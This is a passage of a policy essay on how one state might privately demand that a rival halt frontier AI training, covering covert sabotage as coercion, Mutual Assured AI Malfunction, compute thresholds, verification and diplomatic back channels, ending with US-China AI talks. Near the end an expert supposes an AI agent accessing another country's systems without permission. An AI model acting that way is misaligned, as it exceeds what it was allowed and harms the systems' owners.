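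The 2018 messages made the sender and the demand clear, but they reached people who might have been unable to change Russian policy. An operative who received one could stop work or tell his superiors. The reports do not establish whether the messages deterred anybody. A would have a similar problem if it left its warning in the files of B's engineers. The engineers might recognise the threat at once, but only B's government could agree to stop the programme.

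Perkoski and Poznansky also mention that some policymakers suggested something similar during the Stuxnet operation. If the United States and Israel had told Iran they were responsible, they might have been able to use the failing centrifuges to coerce it. But they would also have lost the benefit of the confusion that was slowing Iran's engineers down.

### What if the target publishes the admission?

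One objection to private acknowledgement is that it gives the target something to publish. The Geneva remarks, for example, appeared in a newspaper within four months. If A admits the sabotage, B can go to the press, accuse A of an attack and ask its allies for help.

Carson's work suggests that the targets of covert operations often prefer to keep quiet about them. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) examines the secret air war over Korea. The United States could have exposed the Soviet pilots who fought in it, but kept their role secret until it declassified intelligence documents about half a century later. Carson calls this tacit collusion. Both sides go on competing, but they conceal what they know because each wants to stop the conflict from growing.

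Carson, as Winter-Levy explains, thinks secrecy reduces two dangers. Hawks at home might force a leader to respond to an open provocation, and rivals might misread each other's intentions and assume the worst. If B's leaders fear their own hawks, they may keep A's admission secret. They may also not want investors and allies to know that a foreign state got into their most important AI project.

But a target can tacitly collude without giving in. In Carson's definition both sides refuse to capitulate, and the Soviet pilots kept flying while the Americans kept fighting them. B might therefore keep A's secret and carry on training. Winter-Levy also doubts that governments can still keep such secrets as well as they once did, now that satellite images are on sale and private investigators such as Bellingcat expose covert operations. He criticises Carson for paying little attention to differences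 in press freedom and secrecy laws. If B has independent newspapers, its leaders may not control whether A's admission comes out.

If it does come out, A can still deny it. *Denying the Obvious* tested whether a denial helps even when there is evidence against it. In three experiments, Americans read a fictional report that a foreign navy had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, along with evidence identifying the attacker. Some then read that the attacking country had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied any involvement. A scale from 0 to 100 combined participants' support for public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war.

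| Attacker and evidence | Respondents | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, identified by independent observers | 954 | Down by nearly 14 points |
| Qatar, identified by independent observers | 477 | Down by about 20 points |
| Iran, identified by witnesses, satellite images, other governments' intelligence and the press | 492 | Down by about 3 points, short of the usual standard of statistical significance |

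In the first experiment, support for an air strike fell by 22% and support for war by 19%. Uncertainty about who was responsible explained about a third of the overall effect. Concern for America's reputation explained another 22%, and feeling insulted explained 10%.

These results are only partly encouraging for A. B's leaders would have heard the admission themselves, so a public denial could not make them much less certain. It might still spare them some humiliation and leave B's public and third states in doubt. But if B published a recording, the evidence would be closer to that in the third experiment, where a denial achieved little. The study also compared a flat denial only with an open admission. The researchers expect silence or an ambiguous statement to calm people less, but did not test this.

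Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon used a different scenario. Their respondents in the United States read that Russia had warned of unpredictable consequences if NATO kept arming Ukraine. An explosion then struck a NATO base in Poland used to send those weapons, and analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit. Pischedda and Cheon found that a denial made no significant difference to support for an air strike or war. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, which summarizes Pischedda and Cheon (2023), reports that people were less willing to comply with the attacker's demand when the attack was unclaimed.

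The choice of attacker may account for some of the disagreement. Russia has nuclear weapons, and many Americans might reject war with it whatever it said. *Denying the Obvious* used much weaker countries, and its researchers expected a smaller effect with stronger ones. If A and B both have nuclear weapons, their situation is closer to the one Pischedda and Cheon studied, so A shouldn't count on a denial to prevent escalation.

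The finding about compliance also casts doubt on A's plan, because the scenario respondents considered closely resembles it. In both, a demand is followed by an attack that nobody admits. But the respondents knew only what Russia said in public. A private admission might persuade B's government to comply even if its public remained unwilling, provided the government could hide the concession.

The risk of publication therefore affects how much A should say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's stopping is worth 40 to A, and that B stops half the time if it understands the message. It has a 40% chance of understanding a hint, 70% for a conditional statement and 95% for an explicit admission. If B publishes what A said, A loses 5, 15 or 60 respectively. Writing *p* for the probability that B publishes, A can expect to gain

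- 8 − 5*p* from a hint,
- 14 − 15*p* from a conditional statement, and
- 19 − 60*p* from an explicit admission.

A should admit the sabotage if *p* is below about 11% and should only hint if *p* is above 60%. In between, a conditional statement is best. A rival that has kept A's secrets before can therefore expect plainer messages than one that leaks. (The sum treats *p* as the same for all three forms. B might find an explicit admission more tempting to publish, which would favour the vaguer forms.)

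### How often cyber operations win concessions

Even if B understands the message, it may not concede. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled data on cyber operations between rival states since 2000. They found that around one in twenty was followed by a concession, and that the successful operations generally accompanied other pressure, such as sanctions, diplomacy or military threats.

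That figure is not the success rate of cyber coercion, because it includes many spying or harassment operations that demanded nothing and misses any concession that a victim made quietly. Both problems make cyber coercion look less successful than it is. But where a state also used sanctions, the sanctions may have caused a concession that the data link to a cyber operation.

Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, argue that coercion often fails whatever the instrument. Years of sanctions on North Korea have achieved little, and the United States dropped millions of tons of bombs in the Vietnam War and still lost. Most cyber operations also do little damage, and victims can often reverse it. Governments use them anyway, partly because they want to be seen to act without risking much. A target that recognises this motive will doubt the government's resolve, as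 O'Rourke argued about covert action in general.

Lonergan and Poznansky expect cyber coercion to succeed only rarely, and then as part of a broader package. A private demand makes the pressure that sabotage puts on B clearer but doesn't add to it, so A would still need another form of pressure to create such a package, such as sanctions or a restriction on the chips that B has to import.

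## What a demand to halt frontier AI training would have to say

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make threats like A's a regular part of relations between great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the fear that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI and bring disaster on them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that seemed to be heading towards superintelligence, which they could do because frontier AI depends on large, exposed data centres. A state that expected such sabotage would not bid for dominance.

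The name MAIM echoes nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds. If the project is already under way, the threat is compellence, with the difficulties Schelling saw in it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

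1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they help show where a message could matter. The first claim depends mainly on what China thinks AI will do. The third depends partly on whether Washington believes China, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. If a clearer demand raised the third figure to 80%, the product would rise to about 34%.

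### A ladder that rivals are supposed to read

The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this ladder clear to one another, and say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. But they also value attacks that leave few signs, presumably because these are less likely to provoke retaliation.

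It is hard to keep sabotage covert and also have it serve as a warning. If B never notices A's covert sabotage and A then launches an overt cyberattack, A will think it gave fair warning before raising the pressure, but B will think A attacked without warning.

A could announce that it would sabotage dangerous projects and keep quiet about specific operations. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project no matter who the saboteur might be. The same is true of hazards in general. A shipping company will avoid a strait where ships keep sinking, whether or not it knows why. But B can't negotiate with a hazard or get relief from it by giving up one activity, so its natural response is to protect itself better.

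Hendrycks and Khoja also write that if all other communication fails, early attacks can signal to B that it has crossed a line. This works only if B knows whose line it crossed and the attack hits one activity while sparing others. Covert sabotage is a poor way to introduce a line, though it can remind B of one that A has already described.

B may also get used to covert sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued at a slower pace. The sample is small, as MIRI admits, but if covert sabotage becomes a routine part of AI development, B will plan for it and stop looking for a message in it.

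### What A has to specify

A's ambassador speaks to B's government, but private companies may be doing the training. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. If A names one company, another can take over the work, and if A names none, B may reply that its government has no such project. A therefore has to hold B's government responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction, even though that government may have less control than A thinks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

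A also has to say which activity it objects to. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Developers then refine it with further training, for instance by rewarding good answers. They can also connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. MIRI warns that a model's abilities can grow considerably after the main training run, in ways its developers don't fully foresee.

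Hendrycks's example of a red line is what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. B might start one with a model it has already trained. If A demanded only that B halt pre-training, B could comply in full and still do what A fears most.

The threshold can be based on a model's abilities or on the amount of computation used to train it. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists critical abilities such as highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, which are close to what worries A. But MIRI notes that developers can't predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, so B might cross an ability threshold without knowing it, and A would find out even later.

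Computation is easier to calculate in advance. Suppose that A sets the limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that B has 100,000 chips, each performing 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. These figures are illustrative. B would reach the limit after

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. But B could stop on day 144, call the result a finished model and begin a "new" run from it. A therefore has to count all the computation that went into a model, including the computation behind any earlier model that B built on.

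"Stop" is ambiguous too, since it could mean pausing the run, deleting the half-trained model or dismantling the data centre. A pause is easy to reverse because developers save copies of the model during training so that they can resume after a fault. Deletion is a larger sacrifice but hard to verify, since B could keep a hidden copy. A might settle for a pause in which B keeps its copies but neither trains nor uses them.

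How much time A can allow depends on how fast the danger grows. If a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, as some critics of MAIM fear, A would have no time to send a demand, wait for an answer and then act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years. Even then, A would have to send its demand early to leave time for B to decide and for A to check.

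Finally, A has to say what proof it will accept. Patell and Guest explain that a state trying to show it has no dangerous AI must establish both that its known systems are safe and that it has no hidden ones. A halt raises the same problem, because B could show inspectors an idle data centre after moving the work elsewhere. To rule that out, A might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout B's territory, which B is likely to regard as spying.

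### A vague draft and a precise one

A could put its demand in vague terms:

> Your pursuit of superintelligence threatens our security, and we cannot accept it. If you do not end this reckless course soon, we will take all necessary measures.

Or it could settle each of the points above:

> By 1 March your government will stop the training run at the northern data centre. Until we agree otherwise, nobody in your jurisdiction will put more than 10²⁷ operations into any model, counting every stage of training and any earlier model it builds on. Nobody will let AI systems carry out AI research unless a person approves each experiment. You may keep saved copies of the halted model, but nobody may train or use them. By 15 March you will admit inspectors from a neutral state to every data centre above 50 megawatts and let them return each month. We will accept the same limits and the same inspectors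 from the same dates. If you do this, we will not interfere with your AI projects. If we suspect a breach, we will raise it with you ten days before we act. If you refuse, we will stop this run and any run that replaces it.

The table compares the ways out that each draft leaves.

| Point | How B could misread or evade the vague draft | How B could still evade the precise draft |
|---|---|---|
| Project | B thinks A means a government programme and leaves its companies alone. | B has a friendly company do the work abroad. |
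| Activity | B replies that it is only improving its products. | A member of staff approves thousands of experiments a day without reading them. |
| Threshold | B thinks superintelligence is years away, so it sees no need to change anything yet. | B trains just below the limit and finds methods that get more out of each operation. |
| Stopping | B slows the run down or renames the project. | B secretly goes on using a copy of the model. |
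| Deadline | B finishes the run before A loses patience. | B keeps training while it haggles over who the inspectors should be. |
| Proof | B publishes a statement of its peaceful intentions. | B splits the run among data centres of less than 50 megawatts. |

B can evade the vague draft without lying or defying anyone. To evade the precise one, B would mostly have to deceive the inspectors or rearrange its work at some expense. If A found out, it would have good reason to conclude that B had refused the demand.

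The precise draft also has drawbacks. Naming the northern data centre reveals that A knows what happens there, which may help B find A's source. A fixed limit will become less useful as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Above all, a precise limit shows B how much training it can do without A carrying out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness for that reason. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to find out exactly where the limit lies. Many laws also use undefined terms such as "reasonable".

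Suppose, with invented numbers, that B gains 10 from any run that isn't attacked and loses 30 overall if A attacks. B will then accept up to a 25% risk of attack. If A announces a limit of 10²⁷ operations, B can train up to that limit. If B thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 × 10²⁷ and 1.5 × 10²⁷, the risk reaches 25% at 0.75 × 10²⁷, so B stops there. The uncertainty gives A a margin of safety. But A might also attack a run that B honestly thought was permitted, and B would see that attack as unprovoked.

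Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. They want states to refine their thresholds through continuing talks. The comparison with law is also limited, because a court can eventually decide what "reasonable" means, and A and B have no court. A may have good reason to be vague about how it would respond to a breach, but it gains much less from being vague about what B must do to avoid one.

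### Objections to the message and to the threat behind it

MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence and argues that MAIM fails several of them. Some of the conditions depend on what A tells B, and others on what A can do, regardless of what it says.

| Condition | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| B cannot do what A fears without crossing the line. | The message, because A chooses the line |
| A can monitor the line. | A's intelligence and B's openness, though A can choose a line that is easier to watch |
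| A can communicate the line clearly. | The message |
| B believes that A is able to carry out the threat. | Mainly capability |
| B believes that A is willing to carry it out. | A's resolve, and how well A conveys it |
| The threatened harm outweighs what B would gain. | Capability and the terms A offers |
| B responds to costs and benefits. | B's leaders |

MIRI considers the main flaw to be the lack of clear red lines that states can monitor. AI systems already help with AI research, and their contribution grows gradually. B can therefore advance by salami slicing, taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, make the same point by contrast with nuclear war, where a missile launch is unmistakable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through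 many small steps, at different times in different fields. He and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully automated research fleet is a recognisable line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. The critics are right that AI development offers few natural stopping points, but an arbitrary line can still work. Drivers can obey a speed limit of 50 because signs show it and their cars have speedometers. A limit of 10²⁷ operations could work the same way if A announced it and both sides could measure it. The objection is therefore strongest against a coercer that relies on sabotage alone and expects B to work out the number.

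Measurement is a harder problem. Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, argues that governments will watch chips and data centres, which are visible, and may miss advances in algorithms or in the use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model released in January 2025, which needed far less money and infrastructure than the leading American models and surprised officials in Washington. He adds that progress may come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, that work may be spread over many laboratories, and that the spying needed to track progress could itself provoke a crisis.

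A could miss a real breach or see one that never happened. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing to superintelligence, and prepares to sabotage the effort, when China is only building a national cloud service. A false alarm would also give B less reason to believe A's promise to leave it alone if it complied. Suppose that A's analysts had a 5% chance each month of wrongly concluding that B had resumed training. Even if B obeyed all year, there would be a 46% chance that A falsely accused it at least once (1 − 0.95¹²). The precise draft therefore commits A to raise a suspected breach with B before acting on it.

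Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They may be right that MAIM is no worse than an unrestrained race in this respect, but A still has to find out whether B has stopped.

A's chances of finding out depend partly on whether frontier AI still needs large installations. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought frontier training was probably highly visible because it required many thousands of advanced chips. They warned that this could change, and that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable only while states could see each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But Wildeford and Delaney had already warned that developers might learn to spread training over many sites or conceal it.

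DeepSeek-R1 showed that a developer could approach the frontier with fewer resources, but a rival with more chips could adopt the same methods and go further. A's more immediate difficulty is that it can see a large data centre more easily than it can tell what B is doing there. B can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Satellite pictures might show A that the northern data centre is running, but not whether B has obeyed.

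Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could get them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because A needs inspections to know whether B has crossed the line but would have to threaten B over that line to get them. This is less of a problem if A makes refusing inspectors itself a breach, as the precise draft does, because A will know whether B has let them in. But A would then have to threaten a project that might be harmless.

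MIRI would prefer lines at an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But the demand would be much larger, because B would have to give up many useful applications of AI as well as the dangerous ones.

Other objections concern only whether A could carry out its threat. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that B could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do enough damage, since security at most laboratories is lax, chip supply chains are fragile and better protection would take time that a developer in a race can't spare. The wording of the demand can't settle this dispute,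 but A should avoid a promise it can't keep. One successful run would disprove the claim "We will stop this run and any run that replaces it".

Fear of retaliation could deter a state from carrying out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American AI project was too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same nuclear threat as proof that vague warnings can deter. If that threat works as well as they suggest, it should also deter some of the attacks that MAIM relies on. They could answer that small covert attacks would fall below the nuclear threshold, but B is also most likely to miss or absorb those attacks.

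Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. B's leaders may find A's demand so strange that they assume it is a bluff. According to Mazarr, most reports in early 2026 suggested that Chinese experts did not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and remark that mutual nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a private threat won't change what other governments regard as normal, because they won't hear it.

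The most serious problem with the demand may be that B loses its project either way. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, argued that halting would cost a state essentially the same as suffering the sabotage. Suppose that a finished run is worth 100 to B, that continuing under attack costs 10, and that sabotage fails 40% of the time. If B refuses, it can expect

0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

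B gets nothing if it halts, so it should refuse. On these figures, B would prefer to halt only if sabotage succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. The threat would force B to spend money on protection, steer B away from the riskiest methods and reveal B's intentions. These are real advantages, but most of them just delay B or give A information, whereas A wants B to comply.

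A could instead make compliance more attractive. If A agreed to halt too, and B valued a mutual halt at 35, halting would be worth more to B than the 30 it could expect from refusing. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, and that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged those projects while racing ahead. A's promise to accept the same limits may therefore persuade B more than a scarier threat would. It also gives B a reason to believe that A fears the technology and isn't just trying to overtake B.

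### What B could signal in reply

Instead of halting, B could keep training and promise A never to use the result to threaten A's survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable to its adversaries.

They find that a state heading for overwhelming power can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. If A leaves B alone, a restrained B might gain 40 from the finished model, while an aggressive B might gain 100 because it would also use the model to dominate A. An aggressive B that falsely promises restraint therefore gains more from being believed than an honest B does, and it would pay any price an honest B would pay, so the payment doesn't show A which kind of state B is. Threats are different, because a bluffer gains less from being believed than a resolved leader does.

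A promise that would be embarrassing to break is not much better. Voters may forgive a leader who breaks his word to a foreign rival and wins, and other governments may be unable to punish a state that has become far stronger than they are. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which B's leaders may be sincere today but change their minds or lose office before B gains that power.

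B could instead put assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and B would forfeit them if it broke its word. In the example, an aggressive B gains 60 more than a restrained one, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 60. It would still have to be worth that much to B after AI had made B richer, which might mean an enormous sum today. Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising costly signals, but acknowledge that it has little precedent.

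More ambitiously, B could make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee. Developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably, and A would have to check that B hadn't altered the model or hidden another. Hardware that prevents a system from acquiring certain abilities might take several years to develop.

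B may not need to remove every doubt, though. A might be unsure whether AI can deliver overwhelming power, whether B is about to get it and whether B would use it to destroy A. If A puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the one before, it sees a 21% chance of disaster. If A would attack at anything above 20%, B could prevent the attack with assurances that lower the last figure to 60%, because the chance of disaster would then be 18%. A modest signal could therefore be enough when A is just above its threshold, but B would have to know that it was. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomatic contact could help B judge whether A believes its assurances and is considering an attack.

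B might also respond by strengthening its defences, which A could easily misread. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state hardens its AI projects while rejecting transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure to keep the peace, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to fear one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient without restricting the pace of progress.

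Companies also have reasons to improve security that have nothing to do with A, such as keeping their models from criminals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important steps in AI security, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. If B followed that advice, it might answer A's demand with a threat of retaliation, and A might see new guards at the northern data centre. A should therefore state in its demand which protective measures it would tolerate, or it may mistake a precaution against thieves for a decision to race.

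## The channels that could carry such a demand

A has to get the text of its demand to B's leaders without publishing it, and in a way that convinces them that A's leader approved every line. A could use a back channel, a secret official line of contact that supplements or replaces open diplomacy. It could also use a telephone call between leaders, or a line that the two governments set up for some other purpose.

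### What a channel has to provide

B first needs proof that the message comes from A's leader and not from a forger, a faction or an official acting alone. On 26 October 1962, Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's chief officer in Washington, and John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, discussed terms for ending the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials took the conversation for a proposal from Khrushchev, but Fursenko and Naftali found no sign in the Soviet records that Moscow had authorised it.

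A also needs the channel to be secret, so that B can give way without humiliation, and fast enough for B to answer before a deadline or for A to call off an attack. It has to allow technical detail, because B's experts will want to ask what the limits mean. A record of the exchange helps both sides if they later disagree about what they promised. The channel must keep working during a crisis, since a demand backed by sabotage may well start one.

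These properties conflict. A written record can leak, and every engineer whom B consults is one more person who knows about the threat.

### The Bolshakov channel

A genuine channel can still mislead. Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. From May 1961 he met Robert Kennedy dozens of times and carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev. Few people knew about the meetings, and both leaders treated them as a direct line. Robert Kennedy believed that a message he gave Bolshakov had helped end a standoff between American and Soviet tanks in Berlin that October.

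In early October 1962 Bolshakov came back from Moscow with Khrushchev's assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. The first nuclear missiles had already reached the island in September. An American U-2 photographed them on 14 October, and the Kennedys lost trust in the channel. Bolshakov apparently hadn't known about the missiles.

His ignorance probably made him more convincing, because a messenger who believes what he says has no lie to hide. A more senior messenger would not have solved the problem, since even one who clearly speaks for his leader may be passing on the leader's lies. Dobrynin, whom Robert Kennedy met on 27 October, had given similar assurances in September without knowing the truth either.

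Such a history would damage A's assurance more than its threat. B can partly check the threat against A's capabilities and past actions, but it has much less evidence for judging A's promise to leave it alone. If A had used a channel to deny the sabotage, B would have good reason to doubt a promise of restraint sent through the same channel.

### What secrecy costs

Wanis-St. John (2016), in *Back Channel Negotiation*, reviews what theorists have written about secret official talks, whose benefits and costs both come from keeping people out. Negotiators without an audience can try out an idea and drop it. Hans Morgenthau, a realist scholar of international politics, complained that publicity pushes diplomats into declarations of principle from which they can't retreat. But the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that secrecy also shields decision-makers from criticism and hides their failures.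 Wanis-St. John adds that negotiators who answer to fewer people may accept terms against the interests of those they represent.

Henry Kissinger's private dealings with Dobrynin under President Nixon ran alongside the State Department's talks with the Soviet foreign ministry. Kissinger called them "the Channel" and justified them by citing leaks, pressure from Congress and an undisciplined bureaucracy. In 1971 he used them to break a deadlock in the talks on limiting nuclear arms. But he worked without the American delegation's experts, and he left it unclear whether a freeze would cover missiles on submarines. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, heard about the exchange only when it was almost complete, and the submarine missiles remained a problem for another year. A and B could make a similar mistake if two political advisers agreed on a limit for pre-training without asking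 how developers improve a model afterwards.

Secrecy can also leave one part of a government unaware of what another part is doing. In 1967 Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, helped the Johnson administration send Hanoi an offer to stop the bombing of North Vietnam. Two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovitch and his friend Raymond Aubrac, carried the messages. American aircraft heavily bombed the area around Hanoi shortly before the two men were due to return, and North Vietnam refused them visas. If A's cyber force doesn't know what the ambassador has promised, it may disrupt B's next run while B is still deciding whether to comply.

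### Comparing the options

If one leader makes the demand directly to another, nobody can doubt that it is his own. But leaders usually talk through interpreters for about an hour and cover many subjects, and neither is likely to know whether 10²⁷ operations is a lot. When they meet in person, reporters ask what they discussed, which makes the demand harder to keep secret.

Intelligence services are used to dealing secretly with enemies, so they can often keep talking when diplomats can't. In November 2022 the director of the CIA, William Burns, met his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, in Ankara and warned him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Burns's rank left no doubt about his authority, whereas Feklisov's had needed checking. In A's case, though, the service that delivers the message might also have carried out the sabotage. B might then suspect that the messenger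 had come to find out how much B's investigators knew.

A hotline can carry a demand quickly, but only if the other side answers. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after a letter from Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy during the missile crisis. The line carried text rather than speech, so it also left a record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

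A third state can carry messages between governments that refuse to deal with each other. Hours after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, it reportedly sent Iran a message through Switzerland, which represents American interests in Tehran and has long experience carrying such messages. Dulles tried to use Nehru as an intermediary in 1953, but Nehru denied passing anything on. An intermediary also learns the secret and may have its own reasons to soften the message.

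Scientists and engineers could settle what counts as training much faster than diplomats could. But B can't tell whether a visiting professor speaks for A's leader or for himself.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on these cases.

| Channel | Proof that it speaks for the leader | Secrecy | Speed | Technical detail | Record | Survival in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Certain | Good by telephone, poor at a summit | Fast if both will talk | Poor | Often only each side's notes | Depends on two people |
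| Intelligence services | Good from a chief, doubtful from an officer | Very good | Hours or days | Fair | Each side keeps its own | Good |
| Military and cyber hotlines | Good for the government, less so for the leader | Good | Minutes | Fair if the line carries text | Good if the line carries text | Uncertain, since either side can refuse to answer |
| Third states | Depends on the intermediary | One more government knows | Hours or days | Poor unless it delivers a text | Fair | Very good |
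| Technical experts | Poor without a mandate | Fair | Slow | Very good | Fair | Uncertain |

A would probably do best to send a written demand through an envoy whom B's leader already knows, then have experts named by both governments answer questions about it. More people would know the secret, but a precise demand is of little use if nobody who receives it can interpret it.

### The United States and China, 2023 to 2026

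The United States and China have agreed to set up a line that might eventually combine official authority with technical staff, although they intend it for warnings about accidents.

The American and Chinese leaders discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, seven months before the separate meeting there on cyber intrusions. Four people who attended the AI talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear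 weapons. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, and that it didn't seem particularly interested.

If Chinese officials took an invitation to talk as an attempt to hold China back, they would presumably take a demand backed by sabotage the same way and distrust any offer of a mutual halt. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the United States, for their part, wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications conceals a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

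Interest in a US-China channel for AI revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided its form. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would draw up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent also thought it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. The following week, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that there would be a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

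Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, then worked on the arrangement. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published a nearly identical text the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

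The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference may be harmless in an agreement to talk, but it could do a good deal of harm in a demand, because the White House's term could cover a chatbot, which is far from what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by superintelligence.

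Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the announced channel or what each side would tell the other. Three experts told the broadcaster VOA how it might work. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing the other country's websites or other systems without permission. He said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought an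 incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

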